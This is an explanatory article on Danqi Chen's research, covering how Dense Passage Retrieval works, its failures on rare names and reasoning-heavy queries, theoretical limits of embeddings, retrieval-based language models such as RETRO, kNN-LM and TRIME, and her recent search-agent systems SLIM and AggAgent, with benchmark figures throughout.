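# Danqi Chen on Dense Passage Retrieval and retrieval-based language models

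## How Dense Passage Retrieval works and where it falls short

Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR) finds the few passages in a large collection of text that are most likely to answer a question. It converts the question and each passage into a list of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers best match the question's. Eight researchers at Facebook AI, the University of Washington and Princeton published it in 2020. This kind of retrieval is common in systems where a language model looks up facts in outside text instead of answering only from what it learned in training.

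Danqi Chen, one of the eight, is an associate professor of computer science at Princeton University, where she co-leads the natural language processing group. She spent the 2025–26 academic year on the technical staff of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

### Finding the passage, then reading it

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions from a large text collection without being told where the answer is. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduced DrQA, a system that did this in two steps. A retriever selected five articles from about five million on Wikipedia, and a neural network called the reader then marked the string of words in their paragraphs most likely to be the answer. The retriever was not trained. It scored articles by the words and word pairs they shared with the question, giving more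 weight to rare ones.

The reader worked well on its own, but the full system did much worse. On SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote about given Wikipedia paragraphs, the reader produced exactly the reference answer 69.5% of the time when it received the right paragraph. The figure fell to 49.4% when it received the whole article instead, and to 27.1% when the system had to search all of Wikipedia, so roughly half of the loss came from picking the article. Although Chen and colleagues attributed much of the drop to the questions, which often make little sense without the paragraph they were written about, a better retriever was still an obvious goal.

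The standard retriever was BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Rare words, such as surnames, add far more to the score than common ones. Repeats of the same word add less and less, and long passages score somewhat lower because of their length. BM25 works badly when a passage uses different words from the question. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020), which introduced DPR, gives the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage about the actor Sala Baker answers the question, but it uses "villain" instead of "bad guy". BM25 can match only the trilogy's title, which also appears in many passages that don't answer the question.

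An embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, gets around this. A neural network produces the embeddings and is trained to give related texts similar lists, so "bad guy" and "villain" can end up close together. Searching by embeddings is called dense retrieval because most positions in the list hold a number other than zero. (BM25 in effect compares lists too, but its lists have a position for every word in the vocabulary and are almost all zeros.) The DrQA team had already tried a crude version that pooled the embeddings of single words, and it did worse than word matching. DPR did not need a very large number of labeled question–passage pairs, though by 2020 most researchers believed a good dense retriever would. It also did not need the extra, compute-heavy round of pre-training used by the one earlier dense system that had beaten BM25 at this task.

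### Encoding Wikipedia in advance

The DPR team took the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018, removed tables, lists and info-boxes, and split the remaining text into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with its article's title in front. DPR uses two separate copies of BERT, a language model that was then the usual starting point for such work. One encodes questions and the other encodes passages. Each produces an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The similarity of a question *q* and a passage *p* is the dot product of their embeddings, calculated by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the products.

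$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

Dense Passage Retrieval encodes questions and passages separately and compares them only at the last step, with a dot product. The passage encoder can therefore process all of Wikipedia once, in advance, and FAISS, an open-source search library, indexes the results. When a question arrives, the system encodes it and looks up the nearest passages, usually 20 to 100 of them. A network that processed the question and passage together could judge the match more finely, but it would have to run 21 million times for every question, once per passage.

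### Training against wrong passages

Each training example consists of a question, a passage *p*⁺ that answers it, and *n* wrong passages *p*⁻, which researchers call negatives. Training adjusts both encoders to make this loss small:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^{+})}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^{+})}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^{-}_{j})}}$$

The fraction is the correct passage's share of the total after each score is exponentiated, which magnifies the differences between scores. Suppose the correct passage scores 2 and two wrong ones score 1 and 0. The share is 7.39 out of 11.11, or about 0.67, and the loss is about 0.41. Now add a hard negative, a wrong passage that also scores 2. The share falls to 0.40 and the loss rises to about 0.92. If the extra passage had scored −3 instead, the loss would have stayed at about 0.41, and the encoders would have learned almost nothing from it.

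Encoding many negatives for every question takes a lot of computation, so DPR reuses passages it has already encoded. Training handles questions in batches, and each question's correct passage serves as a wrong passage for all the others. A batch of 128 questions therefore gives each question 127 of these in-batch negatives without further encoding. Karpukhin and colleagues also added, for each question, one passage that BM25 ranks highly but that does not contain the answer. They tested these components on the development set of Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. They measured top-k accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the first k passages contains the answer.

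| Negatives for each question | Top-5 accuracy (%) | Top-20 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7, from the whole training set | 42.6 | 63.1 |
| 7, from the same batch | 51.1 | 69.1 |
| 127, from the same batch | 55.8 | 73.0 |
| 127 from the same batch, with one BM25 negative added per question | 65.8 | 78.0 |

Hard negatives from BM25 did not help on their own. Without in-batch negatives, using seven BM25 passages per question gave a top-20 accuracy of 63.3%, slightly below the 64.3% for seven random ones. Combined with in-batch negatives, they mattered more than batch size. A batch of only 32 with one BM25 negative per question reached 77.3%, well above the batch of 128 without any. Adding a second BM25 negative did not improve accuracy further. Training thus relied on BM25, the method that DPR was supposed to replace. It also relied on BM25 for correct passages, because three of the five question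 sets came without them and the team used BM25's highest-ranked passage containing the answer.

### The results in 2020

DPR's top-20 accuracy on the Natural Questions test set was 78.4%, compared with 59.1% for BM25. It also beat BM25 by 9 to 18 points on TriviaQA, WebQuestions and CuratedTREC. A thousand training pairs were enough for DPR to overtake BM25 on the development set, which was probably the most useful finding for anyone building such a system.

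Better passages led to better answers. With a BERT-based reader, DPR gave the exact reference answer to 41.5% of Natural Questions, against 33.3% for ORQA, the 2019 system with the extra pre-training. ORQA had a different reader that processed fewer passages, so a cleaner comparison is with the DPR team's own reader using BM25's passages, which scored 32.6%.

DPR was faster than BM25 at answering queries but took longer to set up. It handled 995 questions a second, while BM25 handled 23.7 per processor thread. This comparison favors DPR, because the BM25 figure counts only one thread and the BM25 index was stored in files, while DPR's was held in memory. Encoding the 21 million passages for DPR took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and building the index took another 8.5 hours, compared with half an hour to build the BM25 index.

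DPR lost to BM25 on SQuAD, 63.2% to 68.8%. Karpukhin and colleagues suggested two reasons. The question writers were looking at the passage and reused its words, which favors word matching, and the questions cover only about 500 articles, which skews the training data. Both reasons sound right, and they made the loss look specific to SQuAD. The team also tested a retriever trained only on Natural Questions on two other question sets. It scored only 3 to 5 points below the best trained versions and far above BM25. These results suggested that dense retrieval carries over quite well to new questions.

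### Rare names

A year later, a Princeton group that included Chen found that DPR did worse than BM25 on simple questions about entities. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) built a dataset called EntityQuestions from 24 kinds of fact in Wikidata, a public database. They sampled up to 1,000 facts of each kind and used fixed templates to turn them into questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" DPR trained on Natural Questions had an average top-20 accuracy of 49.7%, and training it on four datasets together raised that to 56.7%. BM25 reached 72.0% without any training.

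DPR did far worse than BM25 on some types of question. On "Where was [E] born?", where [E] stands for a name, DPR scored 25.4% and BM25 75.3%. On "Who is [E]'s child?", DPR scored 19.2% and BM25 85.0%. An unusual name is the most useful clue a question can give BM25, but DPR has to fit the name and the rest of the question into 768 numbers.

DPR may have failed because its encoders were unfamiliar with the names or with the question pattern. The group first sorted the people and things in the questions by how many Wikipedia links point to them. DPR did well on the most popular ones and quickly got worse on rarer ones, whereas BM25 varied much less. Then they trained DPR further on up to 8,000 examples of one pattern, using facts that shared no words with those in the test. Accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, so DPR could handle new names if it had been trained on the pattern.

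The passage encoder caused most of the problem. Retraining it alone raised accuracy on birthplace questions to 72.8%, while retraining the question encoder alone raised it only to 45.4%. A plot of the embeddings showed that, before retraining, the passages answering birthplace questions were clustered so closely that no question vector could easily pick one out. Retraining the passage encoder is inconvenient in practice because the whole collection must then be encoded again.

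Training on birthplace questions didn't help much with other kinds of question either. Afterward, the average accuracy over all 24 kinds was still only 56.2%, and accuracy on Natural Questions had dropped from 80.1% to 62.8%. Mixing Natural Questions back into the training recovered part of that loss but lowered the EntityQuestions average to 47.4%, lower than before the birthplace training. The best fix Sciavolino and colleagues found used a passage encoder trained on a much more varied question set and a separate question encoder for each kind of fact. It reached 68.4%, still below BM25.

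### Questions that need reasoning

Word overlap and similarity of meaning both fail when connecting a question to a document takes a step of reasoning. A math problem and the theorem that solves it may share few words and seem to be about different things. *BRIGHT*, a benchmark by Su, Yen, Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, contains nearly 1,400 such questions from the StackExchange forums, the programming site LeetCode and math competitions. According to *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), annotators collected the web pages that good answers to the forum questions linked to, then added decoys, which are pages on the same topic that do not help. A useful page that no answer linked to can therefore count as wrong, so a perfect score may not be a sensible target.

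BRIGHT uses a measure called nDCG@10, and *DecisionRank* (2026) gives its formula. Each relevant document among the first ten results earns its relevance value divided by log₂(r + 1), where r is its rank. Dividing the sum of these values by the sum for a perfect ranking gives a score from 0 to 1, which is usually multiplied by 100. If a question has one relevant document, the score is 100 when that document ranks first, 50 when it ranks third, and 0 when it is not in the first ten.

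The first results on BRIGHT were poor. SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which led a standard leaderboard for embedding models with 59.0, scored 18.3, and BM25 scored 14.5. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) reran the benchmark and reproduced the scores of eight of the original systems. Reasoning about the question before searching improved the results. When BM25 searched with GPT-4's written reasoning instead of the question, its score rose to 27.0, higher than that of any plain embedding model in the original tests. *Learning When to Think* (2026) built this step into the retriever, using a model that can reason before it produces its embedding.

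Scores have risen quickly since then. The top leaderboard score was 40.3 in early June 2025, and *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) put it at about 46 by the end of that August. On 13 March 2026, according to Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), a system called INF-X-Retriever ranked first at 63.4 and their own system, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, ranked second at 50.9. In July, *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) reported 53.4 for another design in its own test setup, well below the March leader's score.

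| System | What it does | nDCG@10 on BRIGHT | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | matches words in the original question | 14.5 | Su and colleagues |
| gte-Qwen1.5-7B-instruct | compares embeddings | 22.5 | Su and colleagues |
| BM25 with GPT-4 | matches words in GPT-4's reasoning | 27.0 | Su and colleagues |
| Diver-Retriever | compares embeddings trained for reasoning tasks | 29.4 | *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* |
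| AURA | reasons, then compares embeddings | 34.7 | *Learning When to Think* |
| NeMo Retriever Agent | searches repeatedly with a dense retriever | 50.9 | Esfandiarpoor and colleagues |
| INF-X-Retriever | rewrites the question, then compares embeddings | 63.4 | Esfandiarpoor and colleagues |

The leader is still a dense retriever. According to its developers' page, *INF-X-Retriever*, it reduces a long question to its intent, then does a single round of dense retrieval. The gain from rewriting the question seems partly specific to BRIGHT. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues ran the same system on ViDoRe v3, a benchmark of business and government documents, where it scored 51.0. With a stronger embedding model it scored 62.3, but that embedding model scores 64.4 without any rewriting.

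### What a single vector cannot represent

EntityQuestions and BRIGHT leave open the possibility that more data and bigger models will fix dense retrieval. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, argue that part of the problem is geometric. Take *n* documents, each represented by a vector of length 1 with *d* numbers. Suppose that for every possible set of *k* documents there should be some query that ranks exactly those *k* on top, with a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest score inside the set and the highest outside it. Then *d* cannot be too small:

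$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

In the proof, two queries that pick out different sets must be at least 2γ apart, because otherwise the gaps could not both hold. Balls of radius γ around each query therefore don't overlap. They all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which limits how many there can be, but the number of possible sets grows very quickly with *n* and *k*.

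With γ = 0.1, which the team considers typical of real models, retrieving sets of 100 from ten million documents requires vectors of at least 521 numbers. DPR's have 768, so the theorem alone rules out little at this scale. For sets of 1,000, the minimum is 4,257, more than the roughly 4,096 in the largest embeddings used in research. But the true requirement is higher than the bound. To see how many documents vectors of a given length could serve if every pair had to be retrievable, the team used no text and let an optimizer place the vectors freely, with access to the test answers. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 768 numbers can serve at most about 1.7 million documents, far fewer than the 21 million passages in DPR's Wikipedia.

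They also built LIMIT, a plain-language test with 50,000 short documents, each listing what a person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their first 100 results, and further training on similar examples hardly helped. BM25 was almost perfect because the word in the question appears in the correct documents. When the team replaced the liked things with synonyms in a small version of the test, BM25 had trouble matching different words with the same meaning, as in the "villain" example. Its score fell by more than 89%, while the score of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 38.9%.

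The theorem may explain less of LIMIT's result than the paper's title suggests. The small version has only 46 documents, and vectors of 12 numbers can solve it if they are placed freely. Models with embeddings of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers still failed on it, so the length of their embeddings cannot be the reason. Weller and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect other weaknesses in the architecture. The theorem also assumes that a retriever must be able to return every possible set of documents without mistakes, while real users ask for a tiny fraction of those sets and tolerate some errors. It does prove that some tasks are impossible for embeddings of any fixed length, but nobody can yet tell in advance which realistic tasks those are.

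### Dense retrieval and BM25 today

Neither method has replaced the other, and many current systems use one or both as a first pass. A fast retriever picks candidates, and a slower model then ranks them by reading the question together with each candidate. The limit on embeddings does not apply to this slower kind of model. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions in the small LIMIT test correctly when given all 46 documents at once.

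Combining DPR's score with BM25's helps on some sets of questions but not others. In 2020, the DPR team added 1.1 times DPR's dot product to the BM25 score. The sum reached a top-20 accuracy of 71.5% on SQuAD, better than either method alone, but its 76.6% on Natural Questions was a little worse than DPR alone.

BM25 and dense retrievers also serve as tools for search agents, which are language models that choose when to search and what to search for. *AgentIR* (2026) compares BM25 with several dense models in that role. BM25 seems to be the weaker tool when the search needs reasoning, and the agent that relied on it performed poorly in the BRIGHT experiments of *A New Role for Relevance*. Dense retrieval improves a lot when an agent directs it. The NVIDIA team's embedding model scored 38.3 on BRIGHT by itself and nearly 51 when the language model Claude Opus 4.5 directed the searches. Using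 an agent takes much more time and computation, however. On ViDoRe v3, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues measured 0.67 seconds per question for ordinary dense retrieval and 107 seconds for the agent, which also processed about 764,000 tokens (word fragments) per question.

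## The case for retrieval-based language models and the rival designs

The DPR team wanted to answer factual questions. Chen and several co-authors have since proposed that language models in general should look facts up instead of storing them all. Most language models are parametric, meaning they answer only from what training stored in their parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside them. A retrieval-based language model also uses text it fetches from an external collection, called the datastore, when it answers.

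### Reasons to move knowledge out of the model

*Retrieval-based Language Models and Applications* (Asai, Min and colleagues, 2023) made the case for these models in a three-hour tutorial at the language-processing conference ACL. Chen, one of the four presenters, gave the introduction and the closing part on open problems.

Chen's opening slides started with long-tail knowledge, meaning facts that appear rarely in training text. A version of GPT-3 correctly answered only 20% to 30% of questions like "What is Kathy Saltzman's occupation?" Models also go out of date. Chen showed a chatbot that still named Jack Dorsey as head of Twitter because its training data ended in September 2021. Methods for editing facts inside a model did not yet work at scale, whereas anyone can add a document to a datastore without retraining the model. Users can also check an answer against the retrieved text. Chen's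 other two reasons were privacy and cost. Models sometimes leak private text from their training data, so it may be better to keep such text in a datastore, though Asai and colleagues warned in their tutorial proposal that a datastore can leak too. Large models are expensive to train and run, so the long-term hope was that a small model with a large datastore could do the same work.

Chen has a National Science Foundation grant with the same aim. Princeton University lists the project, *Building Next-Generation Language Models based on Retrieval*, as running from February 2023 to January 2028. Waters (2023), in *Danqi Chen and Karthik Narasimhan, experts in natural language processing*, put the award at about $600,000. The project has four parts: a general framework for training these models, faster answers, quick adaptation to new or private material, and better use in applications. Waters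 described the goal as an alternative to autoregressive language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, but the contrast is more precisely with parametric models. Most retrieval-based models are also autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and predict each from the ones before it.

In the 2024 position paper *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, Asai, Zhong and five colleagues, including Chen, went further and called for retrieval-based models "to replace parametric LMs" as the next generation. They argue that many weaknesses of parametric models come from trying to store all knowledge in the parameters, and that making models bigger may not solve this problem. They add to Chen's reasons that developers cannot easily remove a particular text, such as a copyrighted book, from a trained model but can delete it from a datastore. Deleting it helps only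 if the model was not also trained on it.

All of these are arguments about reliability and cost. They imply nothing about what Chen thinks of the risks of advanced AI.

### Three places to use the retrieved text

Retrieved text can enter a language model at its input, in its middle layers or at its output.

The simplest design adds the retrieved text to the model's input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever such as DPR picks a few passages, the system pastes them into the prompt with the question, and an ordinary language model generates an answer from the combined text. The name comes from a 2020 system whose developers trained the retriever and the model together, but it now usually means combining an existing retriever and model without further training. The drawback is that the model has to process the pasted text again for every question.

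RETRO, a system from DeepMind, feeds retrieved text into the model's middle layers. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) observed that extra parameters let a model do more computation and memorize more of its training text. They wanted to replace the extra memorization with a database of nearly 2 trillion tokens. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it finds the most similar chunks in the database by comparing BERT embeddings, and fetches each one along with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. A small extra network encodes this material, and every third layer of the main model, starting with the sixth, can use it while the model writes the next chunk.

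RETRO has one twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters but performed about as well on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Some, but not all, of the gain came from copying near-identical text from the database. The design needs a modified architecture and extra training, but Borgeaud and colleagues found they could add it to an existing model fairly quickly.

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, left the model as it was and changed only its output. Their method, kNN-LM, relies on the idea that recognizing similar contexts is easier than predicting the next word. A model may not know what comes after "Dickens wrote", but it can tell that "Dickens is the author of" calls for the same continuation. The datastore has one entry for every token in a text collection. Each entry holds an embedding of the words before the token, and the token itself.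 To predict the next word *y* after a context *x*, kNN-LM finds the 1,024 stored contexts closest to *x* and looks at which words followed them, giving closer contexts more weight. This yields a probability for each word, which kNN-LM mixes with the model's own:

$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\mathrm{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the datastore's prediction. With λ = 0.25, which worked best on one standard test, a word with probability 0.2 under the model and 0.8 under the datastore gets a combined probability of 0.35.

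Researchers compare such models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of *N* tokens, where *w*ₜ is a token and *c*ₜ the text before it, the formula is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t\mid c_t)\Big)$$

A perplexity of 18 means that a language model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, and it had a perplexity of 19.59. With a datastore of about 3 billion tokens, the same model reached 13.73, which was better than the 15.17 achieved by training on all 3 billion tokens.

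Zhong, Lei and Chen (2022), in *Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation*, went a step further and trained the model to work with a datastore. Their method, TRIME, borrows from the way DPR learns. Searching a full datastore at every training step would take too long, so the other text in the same batch stands in for it. A word *w* gets a high probability if it fits the context *c* directly, or if it followed a similar context somewhere in the batch, *M*:

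$$P(w\mid c)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(E_w^{\top}f(c)\big)+\sum_{(c_j,x_j)\in M,\;x_j=w}\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(g(c),g(c_j))\big)$$

Here *E*_w is the model's stored vector for the word, and *f* and *g* are two embeddings of the context from the end of the network. The sum runs over the places in the batch where *w* came next. The method uses BM25 to group texts into batches, so that similar contexts appear together. Zhong and colleagues tested it with a 247-million-parameter model on WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles.

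| System | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.70 | 3,600 |
| TRIME, using only the current text | 17.76 | 3,600 |
| kNN-LM, with a cache of recent text | 16.23 | 300 |
| TRIME, with a datastore | 15.41 | 300 |

### Obstacles the advocates named

Chen ended the 2023 tutorial with a frank list of problems. According to the closing slides, *Challenges & Opportunities*, kNN-LM cut perplexity from 18.65 to 16.23 but ran 12 times slower, even with an approximate search. An exact search brought perplexity down to 15.79 and cut the speed to 50 tokens per second, 72 times slower than the ordinary model. (The cache accounts for a little of the gain. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, kNN-LM reached 16.37 without it.)

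Nobody knew how these models would scale either. For parametric models, researchers had scaling laws, formulas that predict how the error falls as developers add parameters, training text and computation. No such law included the size of the datastore, and one that did would probably depend on the architecture and training method. A company deciding where to spend a large training budget could therefore predict the result much better for a parametric model than for a retrieval-based one.

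Lower perplexity did not always lead to better writing. Chen cited a 2023 study that found kNN-LM did not improve open-ended text generation. Retrieval-based models also struggled with multi-step reasoning, partly because of the retrieval problem that BRIGHT measures and partly because they were poor at combining statements from several sources. As a possible remedy, Chen pointed to systems that search repeatedly and rewrite the query as they go, such as ReAct and Self-Ask.

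In the position paper, Asai and colleagues add that RAG connects the retriever and the model only loosely. A model trained without retrieval may be distracted by an irrelevant passage or write things that the passages do not support. Training both parts together could help, but it would require re-encoding the datastore repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation. Searching billions of embeddings can also take hundreds of graphics processors or enormous amounts of memory, and there was no standard open-source software for anything beyond RAG. They also concede that retrieval may not eliminate hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported.

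### Bigger models, longer prompts or a search engine

Developers could instead keep improving parametric models. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that larger models improve predictably on a wide range of tasks, a result that Borgeaud and colleagues cite as their starting point. This is a strong argument for larger models, because a datastore can replace the memorizing that extra parameters do but not the extra computation, which presumably matters more for reasoning and open-ended writing, where retrieval had helped least. Asai and colleagues accept that larger models also store more facts, but cite evidence that size brings only minor gains on rare ones. A model's parameters also contain no information about events after its training ended, whatever its size.

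Another option is to put all the documents into the prompt and have the model find the relevant text. This avoids a weakness of RAG, where the model never receives a passage that the retriever misses. The model can also process the documents once and reuse the result for later questions. Lee, Anthony Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach in *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024). With collections of up to 128,000 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.77 on average at finding the right text, compared with 0.76 for Gecko, a specialized dense retriever. At answering questions from the documents, it scored 0.53, compared with 0.52 for a RAG system.

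But those collections were tiny. For Natural Questions, 128,000 tokens held 883 passages, while DPR's Wikipedia has 21 million passages and more than 2 billion words. Gemini's results got worse as the collections grew toward a million tokens, and it was less reliable at finding documents near the end of the prompt. Newer models may do better, but the gap in size is so large that long prompts seem able to replace search over a folder but not over the web. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) adds that long prompts slow a model down and make it harder to see where an answer came from. The two approaches work well together, since a longer prompt has room for more retrieved passages. Chen works on both, and the publication list at Princeton University includes HELMET, a benchmark for long-context models, and a 2025 paper on how to train them.

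The third rival is to give an ordinary model a search engine as a tool. In ReAct, which Chen had mentioned as a possible remedy, the model reasons, searches, reads the results and then decides what to do next. It can change a query that did not work or follow up a name it has just come across. Developers don't have to maintain a special datastore, and they can switch to a better language model as soon as one appears.

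### Built in or added from outside

The tutorial defines retrieval-based models broadly enough to include an ordinary model with a search engine. The camps disagree about whether developers must build retrieval into the model or can add it to a model trained without it. Asai and colleagues believe it should be built in, and they partly blame the limited adoption of retrieval-based models on the habit of attaching a retriever to a finished model. But they acknowledge that the built-in designs tried so far were often smaller and had less training than the leading parametric models, so no fair comparison at full scale exists.

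TRIME compares adding retrieval to a finished model with training the model to use it. Adding a datastore and a cache lowered perplexity by 2.47, from 18.70 to 16.23. Training the model to use stored text lowered it by another 0.82, so three quarters of the total gain came from retrieval added after training. The model had only 247 million parameters and was tested on next-word prediction, so the result is weak evidence of how a large assistant would answer questions.

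The leading assistants have added retrieval outside the model itself. ChatGPT and DeepSeek had both done so by March 2025, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025). OpenAI, Google and xAI also offer "deep research" systems, in which a model searches many times before it writes a report. There is no public evidence that any leading model as of 2026 was trained with retrieval built into its layers or output, as in RETRO or TRIME. Developers publish few details of their architectures, though, so such a model may exist.

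A middle way is to train a model to use an outside search tool. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model with 30 billion parameters, learned to search through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This approach partly answers the complaint that models never learn to use retrieved text, and it doesn't require changing the architecture or tying the model to one datastore.

### Chen's work on search agents

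Chen's recent papers on retrieval also use ordinary models with search tools. Two of them, both published at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, are about search agents.

*Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined why such agents fail on long searches. A ReAct agent that received the full text of ten web pages after every search soon filled its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Search-o1 kept its context shorter by summarizing every page first. When it failed, it had almost always used up its allowed number of searches, and raising that limit was expensive because each search meant fetching and summarizing every result. The paper's own system, SLIM, separates searching from reading. A search returns only titles, addresses and short snippets. The agent then picks a page to open and receives just the section that best matches what it is looking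 for. The model periodically replaces the whole history with a summary.

With OpenAI's o3 model, SLIM answered 56% of questions correctly on BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find on the web, and 33% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. It beat the best open-source rival by 8 and 6 points, respectively, with between a sixth and a quarter as many tool calls. For most benchmarks, the team used a random sample of 300 questions. They also ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with and without search, which shows how much a parametric model gains from an outside tool.

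| Benchmark | Type of question | No search (score) | With SLIM (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | facts that are hard to find | 2.7 | 20.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert academic questions | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSearchQA | questions with several answers | 9.3 | 34.3 |
| GAIA | general assistant tasks | 23.3 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | difficult medical questions | 36.6 | 39.3 |

Search produces large gains when the answer is on the web and the model is unlikely to have memorized it. It added less than 3 points on medical questions, where the model has probably memorized much of the relevant information.

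With o3, SLIM failed on 44% of BrowseComp questions. In about 70% of those failures (30.7% of all questions), the correct answer had turned up during the search but the agent did not use it. This fits the position paper's complaint that models make poor use of what they retrieve, although a better ordinary model might fix the problem as well as a built-in design would. SLIM made things up less often than Search-o1. When the agents gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, 19% of SLIM's statements had no support in what it had read, compared with 46.8% of Search-o1's.

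In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on each question. Several runs may each find part of the answer, but their full records are too long to fit into one prompt. Their system, AggAgent, therefore uses another agent that first reads the eight final answers, then searches individual records for key words, reads the relevant parts and writes a new answer. Chen's National Science Foundation award, which also supported the 2023 tutorial, funded the work.

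The team tested AggAgent on six benchmarks, including BrowseComp, Humanity's Last Exam and two that require long written reports. The table gives average scores for three open models. The middle column gives the scores for the best competing method, in which a model is given only the eight final answers and combines them.

| Model | One run | Combining final answers | AggAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
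| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30.0 | 42.6 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40.2 | 52.8 | 55.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44.0 | 54.9 | 57.3 |

Running the agent eight times and combining the answers produced most of the improvement and accounted for most of the cost. AggAgent added only 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, while summarizing every record first added 41%. How AggAgent searched the records made little difference. With MiniMax-M2.5, it scored 57.3 using simple word overlap and 57.9 using either BM25 or a dense retriever. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the dense retriever was the worst of the three at 45.4. Lee and colleagues suspect that the agent is often looking for an exact name or number, which word matching can find just as well.

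## Whether retrieval makes answers more accurate and current

Retrieval helps most with obscure facts, provided the retriever finds the right passage. A wrong passage can turn a correct answer into a false one. Both effects appear in the study that advocates of retrieval rely on most.

### Rare and popular facts

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact from Wikidata, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. They tested ten language models on the questions, first alone and then with one paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia.

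Without retrieval, larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular ones, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the best version of GPT-3 scored 19%. With a retrieved paragraph, a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on these questions. These models are long obsolete, and current ones can presumably answer many more of the questions without retrieval, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores.

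The table shows what the paragraph did to GPT-3's answers across all of PopQA.

| GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with the paragraph | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 24% | 83% |
| wrong | right | 17% | 88% |
| right | wrong | 10% | 14% |
| wrong | wrong | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and turned another 10% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 7 points. Most of the new errors occurred when the retrieved paragraph did not contain the answer. These errors were more common for popular subjects, which GPT-3 could already answer questions about without retrieval.

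Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed retrieving only when needed. For each kind of fact, they chose a popularity threshold on a separate set of questions, and the system searched only for subjects below it. In the best version, GPT-3 wrote its own background paragraph before answering questions about popular subjects. This version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points better than any system that treated all questions alike. Selective retrieval could also halve the cost of using GPT-3. Small models gained little from the threshold because they needed retrieval for almost every question. Popularity was measured by page views, which are a crude guide to what a model can answer without retrieval, and many real questions have no single subject to look up. Search agents now decide for themselves when to search.

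### Larger datastores

The 2023 tutorial expressed the hope that a small model with a large datastore could perform as well as a large model. Shao, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, using MassiveDS, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens from the web, books, scientific papers and other sources. Retrieving from MassiveDS improved the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 from 64.1% to 77.0% on TriviaQA and from 26.6% to 34.6% on Natural Questions. With a datastore of fewer than 100 billion tokens, it already beat the 13-billion version without retrieval on both. It gained only 3.5 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 2.8 points on medical exam questions, and did not overtake the larger model on either.

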